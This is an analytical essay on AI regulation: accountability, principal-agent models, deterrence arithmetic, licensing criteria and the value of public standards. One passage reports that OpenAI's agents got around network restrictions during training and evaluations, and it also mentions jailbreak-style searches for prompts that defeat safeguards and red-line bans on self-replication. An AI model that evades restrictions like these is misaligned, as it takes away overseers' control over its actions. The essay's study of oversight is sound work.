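# Whether public safety criteria and measured compliance make AI oversight effective

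## The claim and what would count as success

AI oversight is the work of an outside body, usually a government regulator, that can learn what an AI developer does, judge it and impose consequences. A developer is a company that trains an AI model and then releases or uses it. Much of the debate about regulating developers concerns the claim that regulators can hold them to account if governments, developers and experts agree in advance on public criteria for acceptable AI behaviour, and developers show by measurement that they comply. A criterion is a stated condition that a system or its developer must meet, such as a limit on a failure rate or a required safeguard.

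People with quite different interests have made this claim. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) proposed regulating AI on the model of US financial reporting, in which an independent board writes detailed accounting rules, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to report by them, and audit firms attest to the reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators. The most demanding version is in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay that the OECD's AI site carries as its authors' own view. It calls for prohibitions precise enough to test, with developers proving in advance that their systems will not cross them. In September 2026, Chris Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's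 head of global affairs, made a similar case in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wrote that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the risks of their most advanced models, and called for democratically accountable standards and independent verification instead.

O'Reilly would start with the figures that companies already keep and let regulators turn good practice into rules later, much as accounting began with medieval merchants who tracked their own ventures. The red-lines essay would instead set the limit first, even if no developer yet knows how to meet it. It cites nuclear power, where operators must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low before they run a plant.

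### Why a learned system needs testing

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules by which the program handles data. An aircraft's autopilot is very complex, but engineers can predict what it will do and trace its failures to code that somebody wrote. Today's AI models are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes this process in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). People write a learning algorithm, and a computer runs it over the training data to find, by trial and error, the mathematical operations that best achieve a goal such as predicting the next word in a sentence. The result has hundreds of billions of steps, which people cannot currently interpret.

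Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model trained further on samples of insecure computer code. The model gets good at producing insecure code, but it also starts advising people who are unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Nobody wrote that advice into the program, and reading the program would not have revealed it.

Anyone who wants to know how a learned system behaves has to test it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an examination of a developer's claims or practices by someone outside the team responsible for them. California's governor signed bills on both in September 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. Outside researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and predict its performance from published science, but they cannot do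 this with the most advanced models, which companies build under trade secrecy. Hadfield concludes that governments know little beyond what the companies have chosen to disclose.

### Three sorts of criterion

A limit on behaviour states what a system may not do, or how often it may fail. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging self-driving cars by miles driven without a crash, provided that the conditions match those in which people normally drive. Some companies' cars appear to go further between crashes than human drivers do, but people drive in all weathers, while the automated systems may drive in near-perfect conditions or switch off just before an impact.

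Other limits are outright bans. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which Russell and eight others contributed, lists several candidates, including bans on AI systems copying themselves autonomously or breaking into computer systems. Its contributors would like such bans to be clear enough to measure, obviously justified, and the same across places and times. They acknowledge that some of their candidates fall short, because defamation law has grey areas and varies between jurisdictions, and discrimination law protects different groups in different places.

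A capability threshold sets out what a developer must do once a model can do a particular thing. For instance, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. Most people encounter these thresholds in a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer publishes the risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and the actions it takes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) separates two uses for these documents. They can help a company learn to manage new risks, in which case vague wording and postponed commitments may be reasonable. They can also let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, which is how new rules in the EU and California treat them. The study finds that the published frameworks are better suited to the first use.

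A required process obliges the developer to carry out a step, whatever the result. Lehane gives the example of OpenAI's Astra model, for which an evaluation of alignment (roughly, whether the model keeps to what people intend) was mandatory before wider use inside the company. Compliance is comparatively easy to check, since dated records will show whether the evaluation took place. Those records are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because a company can run a poor test on schedule. Limits on behaviour address what people care about, but they are the hardest criteria to verify with a learned system.

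### Four parts that can fail separately

The claim holds only if the criteria are agreed beforehand and published, compliance is measured, and breaches have consequences. Each of these four conditions can fail even if the other three are met.

A regulator could publish a rule against discriminatory AI, test models against it and fine offenders without there being agreement on what counts as discrimination. A developer could still fairly answer that the neighbouring country defines it differently. Definitions can be a problem even within one country. The red-lines essay contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where it is hard to say whether a system that acquires extra computing power for a user's harmless task has broken the rule. The essay proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between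 them case by case.

A government could also gain information about AI developers without publishing any safety criteria. Hadfield and two co-authors have proposed a national register of advanced models in which developers would report their training data, their tests and the risks they know of, with penalties for fraud or omissions. Only the government would see the reports, and registration would not require a model to meet any standard. Publishing criteria might add common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the criteria and knows that others know them, and might give citizens a way to check the regulator.

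The essay that makes the strongest version of the claim acknowledges a problem with measurement, which is that developers of current language models probably cannot prove their systems will stay within a red line. One reason is that the models are opaque. Another is that people deliberately search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, so a low average failure rate in testing is weak evidence of what a determined user can extract. The essay treats this as a reason for developers to change how they build AI. A sceptic could conclude instead that a regulator who insisted on proof would have to refuse nearly everything. The essay accepts that risk because it holds that the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, regardless of what developers can manage.

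*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that independent evaluators can currently look and warn, but not stop. It argues that a record of who decided what makes a company answerable, but amounts to accountability only if it can lead to correction, institutional change or a penalty.

### Who answers to whom

Their distinction between answering and being accountable has a longer history in the study of government. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes the possibility of them because without it the actor is only volunteering information,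 but he does not require the forum to actually punish anyone. Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what the actor publishes.

In AI regulation, the developer is the actor and the regulator is its forum. The regulator also answers to ministers or a legislature, and through them to the public. Bovens describes the same pattern in parliamentary government, where each link between the voters and the lowest civil servant is a forum for the link below and an actor before the link above. A regulator can fail in both roles by not holding a developer to account and then reporting that all is well. Public criteria make that harder, because legislators and journalists can compare the criteria with what the regulator did.

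Customers can serve as the forum instead of a regulator. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a proposal to let developers release AI without asking permission, and to let customers judge it and punish bad performance by refusing to deal with the company. The paper describes this as an extremely forgiving form of accountability. It would also do little for people harmed by a system they never bought.

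It can be just as unclear who the actor is. Many people contribute to a decision inside a large organisation, and outsiders struggle to find out who did what. Courts and regulators often deal with this by treating the organisation as a single actor. That is enough for imposing a fine, but the fine may not affect the people who make the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want a named person responsible for every consequential decision, with a written record of any warning that person overrode.

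Timing is a harder problem. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats accountability as something that basically happens after the event, even when officials anticipate being held to account. Some AI harms cannot be undone, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over these means little unless someone can intervene before the decision takes effect. Bovens's definition allows for this because it includes a forum's veto among the possible consequences. A regulator that withholds permission to release a model is holding the developer to account for testing it has already done, and has much more power to prevent irreversible harm than a regulator that can only fine the company afterwards.

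### Whether accountability can come before agreement

The philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, gives the most direct argument for settling the criteria first. He sets two conditions for accountability. First, the parties must broadly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by which standards. Second, the party that owes the account must be able to give it. He argues that accountability can therefore verify compliance with standards people have already settled, but cannot supply those standards. For example, functionaries who faithfully serve a genocidal regime are, in many respects, perfectly accountable.

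With AI, the standards themselves are often in dispute. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm designed to widen access to loans and reduce defaults. It does both but treats some applicants unfairly. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, results and the treatment of individuals, and test data cannot settle that. He adds that too many standards can reduce accountability because companies can choose the least burdensome ones.

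He also argues that accountability need not wait, because making developers give accounts can expose gross wrongdoing well before anyone has settled the finer points. Records and impact assessments reveal problems that people can then debate, and there is already wide agreement on certain basic rights.

The reply seems right, but it helps less with measurable criteria than one might hope. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI system should not help malicious people build weapons of mass destruction. Yet the World Economic Forum's contributors name this ban as one that is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. Evaluators can agree that such help is wrong and still not know which outputs to count as violations. Two governments can also disagree over whether one serious failure in ten thousand uses is tolerable without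 either accusing the developer of gross wrongdoing. To settle that disagreement they need a numerical limit, which accountability will not provide.

### Three tests of effectiveness

Rosenbacke and colleagues apply to developers the old rule that anyone who says a system is safe must also say what would show it to be unsafe. The claim about oversight should meet the same requirement, but existing research offers no ready measure of success. *LAAF* (2026), a review of work on accountability for applications that use large language models, finds that the literature largely agrees on the relation between actor and forum but not on how to measure accountability, and that enforcement and redress get the least attention.

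Three tests follow fairly directly from the purpose of oversight. The first is detection: when a system or its developer breaches a criterion, the evidence shows it. The second is recognition: the people with authority to act understand that the evidence shows a breach. Detection can succeed while recognition fails. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around network restrictions during training and evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, a failure that better detection would not have helped much to prevent.

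The remaining test, and the hardest to observe, is deterrence, meaning that the prospect of consequences changes what developers do. Bovens notes that many actors foresee a bad judgement and adjust beforehand, so a regulator that never issues a fine may be highly effective or doing nothing. Similarly, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the most informative measure of the power to stop a project is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. Few developers publish such data, so most of the evidence on deterrence has to be indirect.

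No single kind of evidence covers all three tests. Evaluations of AI models are relevant to detection, since they can measure how often a test finds a fault that researchers know is there. Surveys and negotiations are relevant to recognition. They can show whether people who agree on a principle also agree on what violates it, though not whether anyone would act on a violation. Economic theory can be used to predict when the threat of a penalty should change behaviour, under assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. Controlled trials can show that a change in auditing or disclosure caused a change in conduct, but usually in another industry. The record of other regulated fields covers longer periods and real enforcement, but many things changed at once, and few of those fields dealt with products their makers could not explain. Counts of compliance with AI rules concern the right companies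 and are most reliable on whether a document exists or a step took place. The first cases under the laws of 2025 and 2026 come closest to testing the whole claim, but there are still very few of them.

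## Theory: the regulator as principal, the developer as agent

Economists study oversight as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out with information that the principal lacks. Shareholders and managers are the usual example. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) treats the regulator as the principal and the firm that uses an algorithm as the agent. The firm picks the algorithm that it expects to earn the most. The regulator also wants other things, such as fairness or financial stability, and can restrict the firm's choice beforehand or penalize the firm afterwards. The model fits AI developers slightly imperfectly, because a developer never agreed to work for the regulator and can sometimes leave the market, but the regulator still has to influence a developer that knows more than it does.

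The principal may be unable to see what the agent knows (hidden information) or what the agent does (hidden action). For example, a developer might know that its model helped with a cyberattack in an internal test, or it might cut a safety review from six weeks to two. A regulator can deal with hidden information by setting terms that only a developer with a safe model would want to accept. It can deal with hidden action only by attaching rewards or penalties to observable evidence of the work. AI regulators usually face both problems at once. A regulator that receives a good test report does not know what the developer left out or how hard the developer looked for unfavorable results.

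### The regulator's own incentives

The regulator is also an agent, because the public, through a legislature, delegates supervision to it and cannot easily see how well it supervises. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of hierarchy in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent, which it can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will pay to keep it hidden, and the two can share the gain at the principal's expense. The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for revealing the evidence, but the reward must at least match what the agent would offer for silence.

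A developer can influence its overseers without paying a bribe. An official may hope to work for the developer one day, or a testing body that depends on developers for early access to their models may soften its findings to keep it. If a finding would lead to a fine of $200 million, suppressing it would save the developer up to $200 million, far more than any civil service bonus. Heavy fines therefore make it more important that someone other than the regulator can see the evidence.

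### Which measurements are worth using

If a regulator could watch everything a developer did, it could order proper conduct and punish anything else. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström 1979) examines what a principal should do when it cannot observe all of the agent's conduct. It shows that using an imperfect signal of that conduct improves on a contract based on results alone whenever the signal carries information about the agent's effort that the result does not.

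Suppose that 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones get through a year without a serious incident. A clean year is then weak evidence of care, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely with a careful developer as with a careless one. Now suppose that, among developers with a clean year, 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones keep complete incident logs. A clean year with complete logs is about 3.6 times as likely with a careful developer. The logs don't prove that a developer is careful, but they give the regulator information that the clean year alone doesn't. Formally, a signal is worthless only if, once the principal knows the result, the signal doesn't change the relative likelihood of high and low effort.

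This is the best support economic theory offers for measured compliance, because it means evidence can be useful without being conclusive. It also explains why regulators should look at conduct as well as harm. Gillis and colleagues give the example of a lender whose borrowers default in large numbers. The lender may have used a reckless algorithm, or it may have used a sensible one before the economy worsened. A regulator that looks only at defaults risks punishing the lender for bad luck. But a regulator can test a trained algorithm directly before it is used, when it has not yet harmed anyone. It cannot test a human loan officer's judgement in the same way, because nobody can write all of that judgement down beforehand.

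Holmström's result has limits. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is risk neutral, caring only about its average return. Such an agent can bear the full consequences of its actions, which gives it every reason to take care. That exception hardly applies to the worst AI risks, because a developer whose model contributed to thousands of deaths could not pay the damages. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) note in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* that Holmström's condition also relies on a mathematical shortcut. The shortcut checks only whether the agent would gain from slightly more or less effort, so it can miss a jump to entirely different conduct, such as a developer's decision to falsify a test.

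*The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that it is difficult to calculate how much a signal is worth under Holmström's general framework. A regulator may therefore know that a new audit would provide useful information without knowing whether that information would justify the audit's cost.

### Measured and unmeasured work

Tying money to a measure can do harm even when the measure is informative. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and staff who respond strongly to incentive pay. Their answer is that most jobs involve several tasks, some much easier to measure than others, and rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time on curiosity and original thinking, which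 the tests don't measure.

For a developer, the measured task might be a published test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the unmeasured task might be a search for failures nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff, and the safety gained from each task grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so each extra person adds a little less. With 50 people on each task, total safety is about 14.1. A regulator then attaches penalties to the test, which makes its results count double for the developer. The developer's best response is to put 80 people on the test and 20 on the search. Its test result improves by about a quarter, but total safety falls by 5%, to 13.4.

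Measurement can still improve safety despite this distortion if it leads the developer to add enough effort. In the example, if the penalties led the company to hire 12 more safety staff, total safety would be slightly higher than before, even with the same lopsided split. The multitask result predicts that measured results will improve faster than safety, and that safety can fall if the developer moves existing effort around without adding any.

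A related idea is Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. In the multitask case, other work may suffer even though the test still measures refusals accurately, whereas Goodhart's law describes how the test itself becomes inaccurate. For instance, a developer that trains its model on questions similar to the test's can raise the score without making the model any more likely to refuse dangerous requests in ordinary use.

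In his Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from models of narrow performance pay to models in which firms also rely heavily on non-financial instruments. Regulators can use such instruments too. For example, they can require a developer to keep a minimum number of people on open-ended testing, or forbid the team that builds a model from choosing its tests. Both rules make it harder for the developer to move all its effort to whatever the regulator scores, even though neither rule measures safety.

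### When a penalty deters

Consider a developer deciding whether to meet a clear criterion. Compliance costs it an amount c, which includes the profit it loses through any delay. If it breaches the criterion, the regulator punishes it with probability s. If it complies, the regulator may still punish it by mistake, with probability f. The penalty is F. On average a breach costs the developer sF, while compliance costs c + fF. A developer that cares only about money complies when the cost of compliance is no greater, which gives the condition

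F(s − f) ≥ c.

The size of the penalty matters only in combination with the gap between s and f, which measures how well tests, officials and courts together distinguish a breach from compliance. If a compliant developer is as likely to be fined as one in breach, no fine is large enough to deter breaches.

In an invented example, compliance costs $50 million, the regulator punishes 30% of breaches, and it wrongly punishes 5% of compliant developers. The gap between the two rates is 0.25, so the penalty must reach $200 million. The table compares that figure with a fine capped at $1 million and with a fine of 3% of turnover for a company with $40 billion in annual turnover. AI laws contain both types of fine.

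| Penalty | Incentive to comply | Average cost of false alarms to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $1.2 billion | $300 million | $60 million |

With the $1 million cap, better measurement could not deter breaches. Even if the regulator caught every breach and never made a mistake, a developer would save $49 million by breaching and paying the fine. The percentage fine creates an incentive to comply that is six times the cost of compliance, so it would still deter breaches if the gap between s and f shrank from 25 percentage points to just over four.

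The last column shows the cost of relying on large fines. With a fine of $1.2 billion, a compliant developer expects to lose $60 million to mistaken punishment, which is more than it spends on compliance. A company of this size would do better to withhold any product worth less than $110 million to it, however safe. More accurate evidence reduces that cost. If the regulator punished 60% of breaches and only 1% of compliant developers, a fine of about $85 million would be enough to deter breaches, and false alarms would cost a compliant developer less than $1 million on average.

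In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a version with no false alarms. People claim a payment, such as a welfare benefit, and the principal commits in advance to auditing a certain share of claims. The expected gain from a false claim is the payment minus the probability of an audit times the penalty. If the penalty is five times the payment, auditing one claim in five reduces the expected gain to zero. They report that China's export-control authority levies fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export.

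One proof shows that a higher penalty can only help the principal and society, but it assumes an audit that always exposes a false claim and never condemns an honest one. Checking a bank balance may come close to such an audit. Tests of learned systems miss some false claims and reject some honest ones, so a regulator of AI cannot assume that a bigger fine is always better.

### Which criteria can sort a market

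A regulator usually deals with many developers and wants to keep out those in breach without driving away the rest. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) define a perfect market outcome as one in which every non-compliant provider chooses to stay out and every compliant provider chooses to enter. They ask which criteria make that outcome possible.

In this model, the regulator cannot look inside an AI system and sees only evidence of its behaviour, such as its errors on test questions. An evidence distribution describes how often each possible test result would occur if testing went on for ever, and a criterion divides these distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones. To enter the market, a provider pays a fixed fee and picks a licence from a menu. The licence caps the price the provider may charge, and the cap depends on the system's test results.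 The menu works if a non-compliant provider cannot expect to earn back the fee from any licence, while every compliant provider can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the incentives with a pass-or-fail test. Suppose entry costs $15 million and a provider that passes earns $100 million. A provider with a bad model can then expect to profit from entering if its chance of a false pass is above 15%. A regulator can make the test stricter, but a provider with a good model also needs at least a 15% chance of passing to justify entering. In the paper's simulation, which used the same ratio of entry cost to earnings, good models had less than a 15% chance of passing a test that was too strict, and nobody entered.

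Their main theorem is that a perfect market outcome is attainable if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the limit counts as failing. A convex set contains every mixture of its members, so if two models both fail, a service that randomly sends each user to one or the other must also fail.

Worst-group limits show why convexity matters. In an invented example, a regulator requires accuracy above 0.65 for each of two groups of people. Model A scores 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and model B scores 0.5 and 0.9, so both fail. A provider that owns both models can toss a coin to choose between them for each query. Its service then scores 0.7 for each group and passes, although the provider has improved neither model.

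No menu of licences can solve this problem. Under any licence, the coin-tossing service's expected revenue is the average of what it would earn with A and with B, so if neither model can earn back the entry fee, their mixture can't either. An honest developer whose single model scores 0.7 for both groups gets the same test results as the mixture, so a regulator that shuts out A and B must shut out this developer too. Any licence that is profitable for the honest developer is also profitable with A or with B.

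The coin-tossing mixture gives people in both groups correct answers 70% of the time, which is all the criterion requires. Whether that makes it acceptable depends on what the criterion is for. If the purpose is to keep average error low in each group, the regulator could accept the mixture, but it still could not license it without making entry profitable for A or B. If the purpose is to make developers build models that work for everyone, the mixture defeats that purpose.

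Singh and colleagues offer two ways around the problem, and both change the criterion. The regulator can extend the ban to every mixture of failing models. In the example, one failing model scores 1.0 and 0.65 for the two groups and another scores 0.65 and 1.0, so an equal mixture of them scores 0.825 for both. The regulator would then have to refuse an honest model that scored 0.8 for each group, even though it is well clear of the published limit. Alternatively, the regulator can set a limit on a weighted average of the two groups' accuracy. With equal weights and a limit of 0.65, models A and B both pass because their averages are 0.7, but the rule no longer protects the group it was meant to protect, which gets wrong answers half the time.

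A checklist usually has the same defect. A provider fails a checklist if it fails any single item, so the set of non-compliant distributions is the union of the sets that fail each item. That union is typically not convex, even when each of the sets is. For example, A can be a model that is accurate but leaks personal data, and B a model that protects personal data but is often wrong. This is a serious problem for the claim about public criteria, since most proposals for AI regulation contain several requirements. It does not rule out such criteria, because a regulator can tolerate some mistaken admissions or refusals. But a regulator that promises to admit everyone who meets a list of conditions and nobody else often cannot keep that promise through incentives alone.

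Under the theorem, simple limits on averages work. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two image classifiers that distinguished landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appeared in front of water, so a model could do well by using the background. The regulator treated reliance on the background as the breach and issued licences worth more as favourable evidence accumulated. With an entry fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, the classifier trained not to rely on the background reached the maximum, while the one that did rely on it never recovered its fee.

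In another experiment, the regulator set a limit of 0.6 on the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions, but used a convenient estimate that overstates the gap. Non-compliant providers still stayed out, but so did some providers with a true gap of 0.5, which met the limit. Compliant providers began to enter only once the gap was down to 0.45. This is a small-scale example of the harm false alarms can do, and it arose even though the criterion was precise and the researchers knew the true gap.

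These results assume that providers are rational, act separately and want the highest expected profit. An unprofitable licence would not deter a provider that released a harmful model out of ideology or overconfidence. The results also assume that the regulator has only black-box access, so it can query a system and observe the answers but cannot examine its inner workings or training. A regulator that could inspect the service might discover the coin-tossing and forbid it. Singh and colleagues assume this limit because trade secrets often block fuller access. Their impossibility result has less force where a law grants that access.

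### What the regulator needs to know

Simulations give some support to the claim that regulators should settle criteria in advance. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yaghini et al., 2024) models a game between a company that builds a model, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. The company wants accuracy, and the regulators choose penalties meant to enforce their requirements without driving the company away. Either the regulators announce their requirements first, or the company builds a model with guarantees it chooses and the regulators respond.

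The party that moves first sets the terms on which the other has to compromise. In a gender classification task, the privacy regulator used differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A lower "budget" means stronger protection. When the regulators specified their requirements first, they could enforce a budget that was on average 4.0 lower than when the developer went first.

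A regulator that moves first may not know enough about the company's model to choose well, but requiring full transparency can do more harm than good. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) consider a regulator that cannot understand a complex model in full and must rely on a simplified description. They show that the regulator should ban models too complex to understand completely only if its interests differ greatly from the company's, or if simple models predict almost as well as complex ones. Otherwise, it should allow complex models and restrict what their simplified descriptions may show.

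The choice of description then matters a great deal. Many existing tools are designed to preserve as much information as possible about a model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues compare this kind of general description with a targeted one, which focuses on the features where the company's interests are most likely to conflict with the regulator's. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination would closely examine the variables that differ most between groups, even if they explain little of the model's overall behaviour.

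They tested this on credit records. A simulated lender built a credit score from more than 500 features of over 200,000 borrowers. Without any limit, its approval rate was 4.5 percentage points higher for majority applicants than for minority applicants. A limit based on the general description reduced the difference to 0.9 points, and one based on the targeted description reduced it to nearly zero. The score remained a good predictor of default in both cases. When the lender had to use a very simple model, it predicted defaults considerably worse, and the difference fell by only 1.0 point.

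The finding is encouraging for measured compliance because it suggests a regulator can achieve a lot with a little well-chosen information. However, it comes from a simulation of one kind of decision, in which the lender followed its incentives. Discrimination in lending is also an old concern with well-known warning signs, so the researchers knew what to look for.

When a regulator asks for more information, companies often reply that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Either worry can be genuine, but a company with something to hide can also use it as an excuse. Legal scholars have proposed a presumption in favour of disclosure, which the company could try to rebut, when a system's mistakes fall much more heavily on some groups or run mostly in one direction, such as refusing people who deserved approval. Such a rule would reveal problems that leave a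 pattern in everyday decisions, but it would be of little use against a rare catastrophic failure, which leaves no such pattern beforehand.

### What the models take for granted

In most of these models, the regulator already knows what it wants. Yaghini and colleagues can include any goal in their game that a mathematical function can score. Gillis and colleagues give the regulator a measure of its satisfaction with every possible algorithm. A legislature might be able to supply such a measure for fairness in lending, though people would argue about the details. Nobody has a comparable function for whether a general-purpose model gives a malicious user too much help with a weapon. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen criterion could sort the market perfectly and still miss the regulator's real concern, thereby "lending false legitimacy to weak compliance standards".

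The licensing scheme also assumes that providers know their own evidence distribution well enough to judge whether entry will be profitable. This is reasonable for a factory owner who knows what is going into the river, but less reasonable for developers of learned systems. The developers who trained a model on insecure code did not know that it would recommend hiring a hitman, so no contract could have induced them to reveal it. A penalty could still have given them a reason to run more tests, but they would not have known which tests to run. A targeted description would have helped only if somebody had already suspected a connection between training on insecure code and such recommendations.

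In these models, the criterion also stays fixed while the developer responds to it. In practice, a limit written for one generation of AI models may make little sense for the next. Gillis and colleagues describe rules that apply before training as rigid because the people who write them cannot take account of what training produces. They see more promise in rules about the finished model, which a regulator can check before release. Such rules can still be agreed in advance if the regulator publishes how it will judge a model and waits until the model exists to judge it. Enforcing them takes more work because somebody has to examine a complicated system each time, so a regulator short of staff might do better to wait for outcomes that are easy to measure.

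It also matters which company has to meet the criterion. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a chain in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and specialists adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak safety requirements that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than it would be with no requirements. A regulator could then record perfect compliance by the specialists while safety fell.

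The most doubtful assumption is that somebody will impose the penalty. In Das and colleagues' model, the principal commits to its audits in advance and the agents believe it. A real regulator decides case by case, often after the harm has happened, when a fine can no longer prevent it and may hurt employees, customers or a company that the government regards as a national asset. Developers can anticipate this, so the probability s in the deterrence condition is the developer's estimate that the evidence will show the breach, that officials will recognise it, and that they will punish it.

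In the earlier example, a 30% chance of punishment could mean that the evidence exposes 60% of breaches and the regulator acts on half of those cases. If the evidence also wrongly implicates 10% of compliant developers, acting on half of these too gives the 5% rate of mistaken punishment. If the tests remain just as good but the regulator acts on only one case in ten, the penalty needed to deter a breach rises from $200 million to $1 billion. The $1.2 billion fine, which seemed six times as large as necessary, no longer deters breaches once developers believe that the regulator will act on fewer than one case in twelve.

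## Theory: why it matters that criteria are public

A regulator's willingness to act depends partly on whether it expects others to act too. A developer can absorb a modest fine, but the fine is much harder to absorb if the developer's largest customer cancels its contract the same week. An official who expects to act alone against a rich company may wait. Public criteria can change these expectations even when nobody learns anything new about the developer's conduct.

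Public criteria can create common knowledge, which requires more than many people knowing the same thing. Suppose the directors of five hospitals each learn from their own hospital's tests that the same AI model reveals patients' records. If they keep their results to themselves, none knows that the others know. Now suppose they hear the fault described aloud in the same room. Each director now also knows that the other four know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

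### A game between a regulator and a customer

In this example, a developer has breached a criterion. A regulator and a large customer must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to sanction the developer. The table gives the regulator's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Customer sanctions | Customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator sanctions | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Regulator does nothing | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

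If the regulator thinks the customer will act with probability p, sanctioning is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average, or 5p − 2. Doing nothing is worth 0. The regulator therefore acts only if p is at least 0.4, and the same threshold applies to the customer's belief about the regulator.

Suppose the regulator discovers the breach in a confidential report and thinks there is a 60% chance that the customer has discovered it too. A customer that knows about the breach has similar doubts about the regulator, so the regulator thinks such a customer is only 50% likely to act, which makes the overall chance that the customer acts 30%. At those odds, acting would leave the regulator 0.5 worse off on average, so it does nothing, and the customer reasons the same way. Neither acts, even though both know about the breach and would gain from acting together.

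If the developer openly crosses a line that everyone knows, the regulator and the customer each know that the other has found out. An even chance that an informed customer will act is then enough for the regulator to act too.

Making criteria public doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. If each side expects the other to do nothing, both do nothing, and neither can do better by acting alone. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option a focal point if people choose it because they expect one another to choose it. A public limit can become a focal point, especially if regulators have enforced it before. But if three developers have exceeded the limit without any response, everyone knows that too, and inaction becomes the focal point.

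### Law without a central enforcer

In *What is Law?* (2011), Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast ask how a community could deter wrongdoing if no official had the power to punish. They cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently did this. Their model has one seller and two buyers, who buy from the seller repeatedly and pay in advance. The seller sometimes has a chance to cheat, and a buyer can respond to cheating by boycotting the seller for a period.

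In an invented example, two buyers each pay a seller $100 for goods they value at $150. Each delivery costs the seller $55, and everyone values money one period away at 90% of its value today. The seller saves $55 if it cheats one buyer by not delivering. If only that buyer boycotts the seller, the seller loses a $45 profit next period, worth $40.50 today, so it still gains by cheating. If both buyers boycott, the loss is worth $81 today, so cheating is unprofitable.

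The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. One might consider a delivery two days late a serious breach, while another would hardly notice. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a third party, such as a court or a merchants' guild, that classifies conduct as wrongful or not and lets everyone consult the classification. They call this shared classification a common logic. One buyer boycotts the seller and announces the common logic it is following. If the other buyer joins the boycott, the seller learns that it will lose both customers in future for conduct the third party would call wrongful.

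The second buyer joins the boycott to protect itself, giving up some trade now to deter the seller from cheating it later. This is worthwhile if the common logic covers enough of the wrongs it fears. Suppose the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in one period out of five. Without deterrence, a buyer then earns an average of $20 a period, which it gives up while it boycotts. The second buyer boycotts for one period, and needs the common logic to cover only about 7% of the wrongs it fears. The first buyer has to boycott for two periods without knowing whether the other will follow. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will, it needs the common logic to cover about 31% of the wrongs it fears. Whoever moves first against an AI developer will likewise need a criterion that fits its own concerns fairly well, but not so closely that nobody else joins.

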